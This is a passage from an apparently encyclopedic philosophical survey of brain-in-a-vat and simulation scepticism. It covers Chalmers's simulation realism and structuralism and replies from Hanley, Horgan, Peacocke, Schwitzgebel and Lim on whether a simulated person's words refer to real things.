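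Some philosophers hold that the meaning of every word depends on the speaker's surroundings. Chalmers replies that Putnam's examples support this only for names, words for natural kinds and the like. Justin Fisher gives a better argument. He imagined a species whose brains work properly only under regular pulses of cosmic rays. One of these creatures could be driving a car while its brain is, for a moment, physically identical to that of a creature playing the saxophone in a world without the pulses. The two could then have quite different thoughts, perhaps even when both use the word "and". Chalmers accepts this, but his test does not count the two brains as duplicates, because they are disposed to do different things next and so do not work in the same way. Saving Putnam's argument would require two speakers who pass the test and still mean different things by "computer".

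Putnam suggested that an envatted brain's word "tree" might refer to features of the program, so that its beliefs about trees would be true. Chalmers agrees that the beliefs are true but denies that a causal theory of reference can show it, because Putnam's constraint makes a causal connection necessary for reference but not sufficient. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers gives the example of phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought was released in burning. A real chemical process may have caused them to use the word, but the word referred to nothing. Anyone who thinks that the brain in a vat is deluded can likewise say that the program causes it to use the word "tree" but that the word refers to nothing.

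Putnam's appeal to the causal theory also gives no reason to think that the brain's belief "I am talking to three philosophers" is true. The words "three" and "philosopher" are neutral, so they cannot have come to refer to features of the program.

Chalmers holds that his argument does not presuppose a theory of reference. He first asks what we should say exists if physics rests on computation, then draws his conclusions about words from the answer. But phlogiston is a problem for this procedure too. When chemists learned how burning works, they concluded that there was no phlogiston, whereas physicists who discovered quantum mechanics did not conclude that there were no tables. Chalmers needs the discovery that we are simulated to be like the second case, and it probably would be. The chemists' theory required burning things to give off a substance that does not exist, while our everyday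 beliefs about tables assume very little about what underlies tables.

### "I have hair"

At the beginning of *The Matrix*, the hero, Neo, thinks "I have hair", but his body, in a pod, is bald. Chalmers argues that Neo's belief is still true.

If we are not simulated ourselves and describe Neo from outside, he has no hair in our sense of the word. But his word "hair" has only ever been connected with something in the program, which we can call virtual hair, and he does have that. So we should also say that he speaks the truth when he says "I have hair", just as someone on Twin Earth speaks the truth when she calls XYZ "water".

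If we are the ones in the simulation, our word "hair" refers to what grows on the heads we see around us, which consists of bits. So we have real hair, and it is made of bits, although people outside the simulation might call it virtual.

This is why "if I *am* in a matrix" and "if I *had been* in a matrix" lead to different answers about whether I have hair. If I am in one, I do have hair, because my word "hair" has always referred to the hair in the program. Assuming that I am not in one, I would not have had hair if I had been, because I am using the word as it works here to describe a situation that never arose. Similarly, if our rivers turn out to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ. But given that they contain H2O, rivers of XYZ would not have contained water.

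Chalmers claims that his two hypotheses are equivalent only for the first kind of question, which asks what is true if I am actually in a matrix. In that case, physics is computational underneath. But if I had been in a matrix, physics would not have had to be computational, since the computer might have been an ordinary machine made of ordinary matter.

The sceptic's second line was "If I am a brain in a vat, I have no hands". She is asking what may actually be the case, which is the first kind of question, and on Chalmers's view her line is then false. It seems true because we picture a brain on a laboratory bench and describe it from outside the vat. She could say instead that I may be a *handless* brain in a vat. Chalmers replies that she would then be assuming what she had to show, that a person who gets all their experience from a computer has no hands.

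Beliefs about friends are a separate case. "Friend" is a neutral word, so an envatted person who thinks "I have friends" is right only if they have friends in our sense. Chalmers thinks they can have such friends, since their friends may live in the virtual world too. But these friends must be conscious, so either each has a mind connected from outside, as most people in the film do, or computation must be enough for consciousness.

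### Simulations that deceive in part

Chalmers reaches different verdicts when the simulation covers only part of a universe or when the person has not always been in it.

According to Chalmers, if someone connected me only yesterday to a simulation in which I flew to Las Vegas, my words keep their old reference, so I am wrong about where I am now but right about my earlier life. If the simulation and I both began recently, and I came with a full set of memories, my beliefs about the room around me are true but much of what I believe about the past is false, as it would be if the physical world had begun recently with fossils already in the ground. Chalmers later softened the second verdict. Whoever gave me the memories would have needed some model of the past to produce them, and he is inclined to think that this model would make many of my beliefs about the past true.

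In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulation covers only California, and a driver who heads for Nevada finds the road closed. People there are right about what is nearby but wrong about what is far away. A more careful simulator could add places as people travelled to them, while keeping a record of everything settled so far. Chalmers compares this to *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives among actors and stage sets without knowing it, and considers Truman more deceived than Neo. Simulators might also save effort by leaving out particles and tracking only things the size of tables. People inside would then be right about the tables but wrong about physics. The same reasoning applies to Descartes's demon. If he works out what to show someone by modelling a whole world in his head, that model is the person's physical world.

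Chalmers finds only one hypothesis that threatens all these beliefs at once, which is that nothing causes a person's experiences and they form an orderly series by coincidence. There would then be no trees, because the person's various experiences of a tree would have no common source. On every other hypothesis, something explains the order in the person's experience, and he argues that whatever explains it must have enough structure to make some of the person's beliefs true.

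Chalmers rules this hypothesis out because it explains our experience so badly. Philosophers have long tried to answer the sceptic by arguing that an ordinary physical world explains experience better than a demon or a computer does. This is difficult to show because a computer would also explain experience rather well. Chalmers has to show only that some explanation is better than none. A modern version of the threat comes from physical theories on which an infinite universe would repeatedly produce brains like ours by chance. Chalmers replies that if we were such brains, we would have no reason to trust our physics, and that most such brains would have disordered experiences, unlike ours.

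However, the sceptic does not need a single hypothesis that threatens all my beliefs. She can use recent envatment to challenge what I see and recent creation to challenge what I remember, and Chalmers accepts that a series of such doubts may cover all my beliefs one at a time. In 2003 he suggested that these partial hypotheses are less simple than a lifelong simulation of a whole world, since they need one explanation for what is near or present and another for what is distant or past. But if we take simulations seriously because of Bostrom's argument, simplicity may matter less than the resources a simulation requires. By Chalmers's account, a local simulation needs far fewer resources to start, although it takes more work to keep going, and simulators might choose to run very many of them.

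### Hanley's desert city

Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, accepts that virtual objects exist and that a lifelong brain in a vat can refer to them. His objection concerns words for kinds. Such a brain might be in a laboratory in Tucson, Arizona, but have the experiences of someone who lives far from there. When it thinks "I am not in Tucson", its word "Tucson" refers to a virtual place, and the belief is true. But it might also think "I am not in a desert city", and "desert" and "city" seem to be as neutral as "friend". A name refers only to the individual it is causally connected to in the right way, whereas a word for a kind applies to everything of that kind, including things the speaker has never encountered. The brain's words "desert city" therefore apply to the real Tucson, where the brain is, so its belief looks false, or perhaps true of one world and false of the other.

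Hanley calls this predicament "semantic strangeness". A person cannot tell whether they are in it, because they know neither whether they are a brain in a vat nor exactly which of their words are neutral. Hanley concludes that the sceptic can use this uncertainty to renew the sceptical argument.

He considers one way out, which is that even "city" might depend on what a thing is made of, so that the brain's word applies only to cities made of bits. (Hanley calls this "global structuralism". It differs from the structuralism Chalmers later defended, on which the pattern of causes and relations matters and the material does not.) But the simulators might also live in a simulation, in which case their cities would be made of bits too and the brain's word would apply to them. I cannot tell whether I am unsimulated, simulated from a world of ordinary matter, or simulated from a world of bits,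 and in the last case the strangeness returns.

The best reply available to Chalmers draws on his earlier discussion of a brain that thinks it is walking in the sun when it is alone in a dark room. He says that the brain is in the dark room but the person is not. Similarly, if Descartes was right, my mind is not in space at all, but I can still be out in the sun, and an angel who inspected my mind and told me otherwise would be wrong. Chalmers can add his claim that, for an envatted person, "in" refers to a relation between things in the program. The person does not stand in that relation to the Tucson where the laboratory is, so the belief "I am not in a desert city" is true, even if "desert city" is neutral.

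The worry about simulators who are themselves simulated has a similar answer. Chalmers holds that "mass" refers to the property that plays a certain role *for us*, by causing our experiences and governing what we observe. If the simulators' mass also consisted of bits, our word would still not refer to it.

An envatted person who believes "I am not envatted" is mistaken, and no account of spatial words will change that. But Chalmers chose the word "envatted" so that the hypothesis could be true of us. Sweeping denials could also be false. "No city has a billion inhabitants" would be false if the simulators had built one that size, unless "no city" covers only the cities in the speaker's own world. It could be false in the same way without any simulation, if a distant galaxy had such a city. Both of Hanley's main examples are denials, whereas Chalmers set out to defend positive beliefs about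 the world. An envatted person in virtual Tucson who thinks "I am in a desert city" is right, even if "desert" and "city" are neutral.

All this depends on "in" not being neutral. If I grasp directly what it is for one thing to be inside another, as I seem to grasp what it is for there to be two of something, then an envatted person means the same by "in" as I do. The problem would then extend well beyond denials, to beliefs such as that one is in a city or a room. These might be false because the parts of the computer that simulate a person need not be inside the parts that simulate the room.

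## Reality+ and the new attempt to rule out a simulation, 2018 to 2026

Chalmers had said that spatial words such as "in" refer to whatever relations cause our spatial experiences. In 2018 he made this part of a general theory, structuralism, which holds that the physical world's pattern of causes and relations makes our claims about it true, regardless of what carries that pattern. The same theory underlies his book *Reality+* (2022).

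### From shared structure to shared truth

The theory uses a method that Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed for removing technical words from a scientific theory. For example, we can start with the full physical theory of charge, including how charge affects what we observe, then replace the word "charge" with a variable and state only that *some* property behaves in all these ways. In symbols, T(charge) becomes ∃φ T(φ). The two statements are equivalent if "charge" means only "the property that plays this role".

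Chalmers extends this to everyday claims. "There is an object with a mass of two kilograms three metres from me" becomes:

∃x ∃φ ∃ψ (R₁(φ) & R₂(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3)

Here R₁ describes the role of mass and R₂ the role of distance. These descriptions cannot use logic and mathematics alone, because Max Newman showed in 1928 that a purely logical description would be true of any world that contains the right number of things. Chalmers therefore keeps a few other words, such as "cause", "law" and "natural property", along with words for conscious experience.

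His argument then runs:

1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a structural claim.
2. If the structural equivalent of a positive physical claim is true in an unsimulated world, it is also true in a full simulation of that world.
3. So every positive physical claim that is true in the unsimulated world is true in the simulation.

The conclusion is about what is true if we are actually in the simulation. The word "positive" excludes claims such as "nothing exists beyond our universe", which would be false if simulators existed.

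In support of line 2, Chalmers points out that a full simulation contains a data structure for every object and a value for every property. These affect one another, and eventually the simulated person's experience, in the same pattern as the originals. Jonathan Vogel objects that the pattern is not quite the same, because in a simulation mass is not a fundamental property, no law is unbreakable, and a central processor may carry every influence from one object to another. Chalmers agrees, but denies that these differences stop the word "mass" from applying. If physicists found that mass derives from something deeper, or that a god carried every causal influence, we would not conclude that nothing has mass.

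A simulation of the Empire State Building raises a different problem, because the building has a mass of 331 million kilograms while the circuits that simulate it might weigh a few grams. Chalmers avoids the absurd result that the simulated building has the same mass as the real one by saying that "mass" refers to the property that plays the mass role in our own world. "Computer", by contrast, applies to anything with the right organisation, so it is plausibly neutral. Structuralism can therefore account for words like "philosopher", which Putnam's causal constraint could not.

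*Reality+* also gives a shorter version of the argument, which Chalmers restates in his précis: photons are whatever plays the photon role; if we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role; so if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities. Someone who rejects this has to say what more being a photon requires than playing that role. That is hard to do for photons, but many people think they can say what more space requires.

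### Is space whatever plays the role of space?

On Chalmers's account, the role of space has three parts. Things move through space continuously, things closer together tend to interact more, and a thing's distance from us tends to cause us to experience it as being at that distance.

Terry Horgan rejected this in a 2024 commentary on the book. According to Chalmers, Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that we attribute those properties to the things around us. On this view, a brain in a vat attributes the same properties in the same pattern, but the things around it lack them, so most of its beliefs are false.

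Chalmers agrees that experience presents space as a fixed, Euclidean container for everything, which he calls Edenic space, just as it presents redness as a simple quality of an apple. If we are in a simulation, there is no such space. But according to modern physics, there is none in an unsimulated world either, since space is not Euclidean, distances depend on a frame of reference, and space may not be fundamental. Even so, some people are six feet tall. Horgan accepts a similar account of colour, on which our colour experiences are always misleading but the judgment that an apple is red is often true. He does not extend it to space because he thinks the space we experience exists.

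Relativity helps Chalmers less than he suggests. At everyday speeds and sizes, space is so nearly Euclidean that Horgan could say it resembles the space we experience closely enough, whereas locations in a computer's memory do not resemble that space at all. The possibility that space arises from something non-spatial is better evidence for Chalmers. If it does, what lies underneath might, as in a simulation, look nothing like the space we experience, but we would still say that people are six feet tall. Horgan replies that digital properties are not eligible to be what our spatial judgments are about, but Chalmers finds both the conditions for eligibility and their justification unclear.

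Christopher Peacocke argues that something can play the role of space without being spatial. He imagines a world with two dimensions of space, filled with sounds. Each sound interacts only with sounds close to it in pitch, and sounds can move through pitch as well as from place to place. Pitch therefore plays the role of space in motion and interaction, but Peacocke says it is not a spatial dimension.

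Chalmers answers that "space" refers to whatever plays the role in *our* world, so something else could play it in another world without being space. To test his view, we should suppose our own world has always been like this, with differences in pitch causing our experiences of height, for example. Chalmers thinks we would then say we had discovered what height consists of. If pitch affected only motion and interaction and caused no spatial experiences, he thinks it is less clear that we would say this.

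Peacocke argues that the link with experience makes the account circular, because it explains space as what causes spatial experiences, and spatial experiences as those that present things as being in space. To break the circle, Chalmers says that a spatial experience is one that presents Edenic space, and that actual space is whatever plays the right role in causing such experiences. He adds that we can recognise spatial experiences before we know what space is. His first answer relies on something close to the direct grasp of space that Horgan insists on. Chalmers and Horgan still disagree about whether our ordinary beliefs are true only if the world contains the space that we grasp in this way.

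If they are, Chalmers can still make the weaker claim that a simulated person would be wrong about space but right about the structure of the world, including what causes what. That would limit the sceptic's conclusion, but it would no longer show that the person had hands.

### What if the simulation is small?

Structuralism helps most if the simulation is complete. Champagne (2026), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, objects that Chalmers starts from a perfect and permanent simulation, which may not be feasible to build. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, considers what simulations somebody might actually run. He puts the probability that we are simulated at 0.1% to 1%. But if we are, he thinks there is a substantial chance that our simulation is small or brief enough to make many everyday beliefs false. It might contain a few dozen people listening to a philosophy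 talk, or a single city, with invented news from elsewhere and false memories for returning travellers.

His main reason is the resources a simulation would need. We run many small simulations ourselves, while our planet-sized ones, such as climate models, represent people only in aggregate. He doubts that anyone can judge whether it would be easier to simulate a whole planet or to simulate one city and fake the rest.

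Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, asks where the false memories would come from. Suppose he is in a simulation of only New York and remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. Something must have produced Schwitzgebel's side of the conversation, and a convincing version would have to be close to a full simulation of him. The same is true of everyone else New Yorkers remember talking to, and of the people they know in turn, so the simulation would soon contain billions of people.

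That leaves tiny simulations, such as one of a person who thinks about philosophy for a few minutes and is then deleted. These would take little computing power, but each would contain very few people. If there are a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, a thousand times as many people live in the large ones. For as many people to live in the tiny ones, they would have to be so easy to run that there were about a billion of them for each large one.

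Even so, Chalmers would probably allow at least a one-in-ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is small, and Schwitzgebel counts that as substantial. Chalmers also sets aside simulators who control minds, because he thinks mind control raises a separate sceptical problem. This exclusion affects one of Schwitzgebel's suggestions, that simulators could rewrite people's memories whenever they noticed an inconsistency. Chalmers concedes that code may be easier to manipulate than a brain.

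Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that anyone who seriously suspects they are simulated must also suspect that their memories are fabricated and their background knowledge is worthless, including the knowledge that made them suspicious. Chalmers replies that this does not follow if simulation realism is true. Godfrey-Smith (2025) responds in *Simulation Scenarios* that he does not take the simulation hypothesis seriously. His doubts concern how likely it is, whereas Abraham Lim claims to refute it outright by extending Putnam's argument.

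### Designers who know about brains

Button's short argument needs the premise that the word "brain", as used by a brain in a vat, does not refer to brains. This is easy to defend in Putnam's universe, which has no designers. But Bostrom's simulators may well have studied brains and have a word for them. The people they simulate might inherit that word's reference from them, as we inherited the reference of "dodo" from people who had seen dodos.

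That depends on how the designers build the simulation. If they supplied a ready-made language, the word "brain" would have a history leading back to real brains. Generations of use among simulated brains might still change what it referred to, as ten years on a duplicate Earth would change the reference of Wright's word "Edinburgh". If the language developed inside the simulation, the word might be linked to real brains in another way, because the designers could have modelled the simulated brains on them. This would be like learning a word from pictures, except that we take a picture to show something else, whereas simulated people would take the things in their skulls to be the brains themselves.

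Button had considered a related case, Vat Earth, a planet of lifelong brains in vats in a universe that also contains an ordinary Earth. He was inclined to treat these brains like Brian, as long as the two planets had no contact. But if people from Earth visited and tapped on the vats, he did not know how to begin deciding whether that would change what the brains' words meant. Lim thinks Bostrom's simulations are even harder to judge, because the simulators can act directly on the people inside.

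Lim starts with what he calls the Easy simulation, which our descendants run using technology we can foresee from known physical laws. He gives two reasons why we cannot be in it. First, we learn physical laws by observing reality, which a simulated person has never done, so anyone who cites those laws as evidence that she is simulated has already assumed that she is not. Second, a simulated person cannot have descendants who are simulating her.

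Neither reason weakens Bostrom's argument much. The first assumes that simulated people never observe anything real, which Chalmers denies. It also fails to address Bostrom's reply that we can suppose we are not simulated, take our evidence at face value, and see what follows. The second shows only that "our descendants" would be the wrong name for the simulators, who would be descended from the people whose history the simulation copies.

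### Simon's thoughts

The Hard simulation drops both assumptions. Some civilisation runs it using physical laws unknown to the people inside, who have never knowingly communicated with anyone outside. Simon is one of these people. He has never studied a real brain, and neither have his teachers, so Lim argues that his word "brain" could refer to brains only if the simulators secretly made it do so. He calls this "Manipulation" and grants, for the sake of argument, that it happens. Simon then reasons as follows:

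1. I might be in the Hard simulation.
2. Whether or not I am, my word "brain" refers to brains.
3. If I am in it, neither I nor anyone I have met has ever dealt with a brain.
4. So if I am in it, I understand the word "brain" solely because of the simulators.

Simon remembers a biology lesson in which his teacher showed the class a donor's brain. If he is simulated, the effort he made to understand the lesson taught him nothing about brains. Lim infers that Simon's use of the word has never relied on reason. But step 4 itself contains the word "brain", so Simon must admit that he is not relying on reason in thinking it. Lim calls this incoherent and concludes that anyone in the Hard simulation must deny being in it. (In another version, Simon supposes that the simulators have adjusted only his own word, and he reaches the same impasse.)

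The conclusion about reason does not follow, because how Simon came to understand a word does not affect whether he can reason with it. Suppose a surgeon implants in me an understanding of the word "oboe". If I then learn that all oboes are woodwinds and that this instrument is an oboe, I can work out by reason that it is a woodwind. Simon can likewise see that step 4 follows from the steps before it, whoever gave him the word.

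*Simulations, Skepticisms, and Transcendental Arguments*, Lim's sequel, applies the argument to brains in vats. Lim reports a similar objection there from a reviewer, who asked why an account of how words refer should exclude the use of reason. Lim answers that a person who accepts such an account of her own words must also accept that her understanding of them does not rely on reason. This answer restates the disputed step without defending it.

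Even if Simon's thought were incoherent, Lim would still have to show that *I* am not simulated. He argues, for instance, that I am not in Simon's position because I can comprehend the Hard simulation and Simon cannot. But if Lim is right about Simon, a simulated person would be equally sure of comprehending it. Lim also argues that I cannot coherently hold both that I am simulated and that I must deny being simulated. However, a claim can be true even if the person it describes cannot coherently accept it. For example, it would be strange to think "It is raining and I do not believe that it is", but this is often true of somebody.

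Barry Stroud objected that arguments of this kind show at most how we must think, not how the world is. Lim replies that a sound argument about what nobody can coherently think belongs to logic rather than psychology. He tentatively suggests that if we cannot conceive of a claim being true, its negation is true, because one of the two must be. But that principle does not settle which one is true. For example, nobody can think "there are no thinkers" and be right, yet there was presumably a time when there were none.

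The sequel also addresses the sceptical claim that I might be *completely* deluded about the external world. Lim's character Del works out that if she is completely deluded, her world contains no undeluded person. That would be a truth about the external world, and a completely deluded person cannot believe any such truth. The argument shows that nobody can correctly believe that she is wrong about everything, but a sceptic can weaken the claim to "almost everything" and lose little.

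Lim also denies that we could be in a simulation whose makers will one day reveal themselves. Bostrom had imagined them doing this by making a window with an announcement appear in front of us. Lim says the news would be so staggering that we would doubt whether we had ever had a thought. Perhaps we would, but a person can be badly shaken by news she fully understands.

### Is one word enough?

Chalmers holds that Putnam's argument cannot rule out a simulation, because "simulation" is a neutral word. Lim is not sure that this is correct, but argues that it would not matter. One word that refers differently is enough:

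1. When a simulated person uses the word "brain", it does not refer to brains.
2. When I use the word, it does.
3. So nobody is simulating me.

The argument is valid, and it does not need "simulation" to be one of the words that change their reference. Disquotation guarantees line 2, whatever brains turn out to be. The problem is line 1. Suppose that I am simulated. The things I have always called brains are then simulated too, and my word "brain" refers to them. So I am a simulated person whose word "brain" refers to brains, and line 1 is false. I could be sure of line 1 only if I already knew that the brains around me were not simulated.

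Lim could say that line 1 is about the brains in the simulators' world. Line 1 may then be true, but line 2 would have to mean that *my* word refers to those brains, and disquotation does not establish that.

Button's argument avoids this problem because his sceptic says that I am a *brain* in a vat. She uses my word "brain" for the thing in the vat, so her hypothesis can be true only if that word applies to something outside the world I have experienced, and the causal constraint rules this out. The hypothesis that I am simulated does not require "brain" to apply to anything outside that world, so it can be true even if everything I call a brain consists of bits. The neutrality of "simulated" therefore matters to Lim's argument after all, because I can suppose that I am simulated without supposing anything about brains outside the simulation.

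Lim also cannot use the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's defence of Button's first line, which relied on the idea that the things I call trees might be features of a program. That defence is a good answer to a sceptic who says my beliefs are false, but if trees are features of a program, I am still in a simulation.

The same supposition undermines step 3 of Simon's reasoning. If he is simulated, the object his teacher held up in the biology lesson was a brain in his sense of the word. He learned about brains by looking at it and thinking about what he was told, so the simulators did not need to give him the word.
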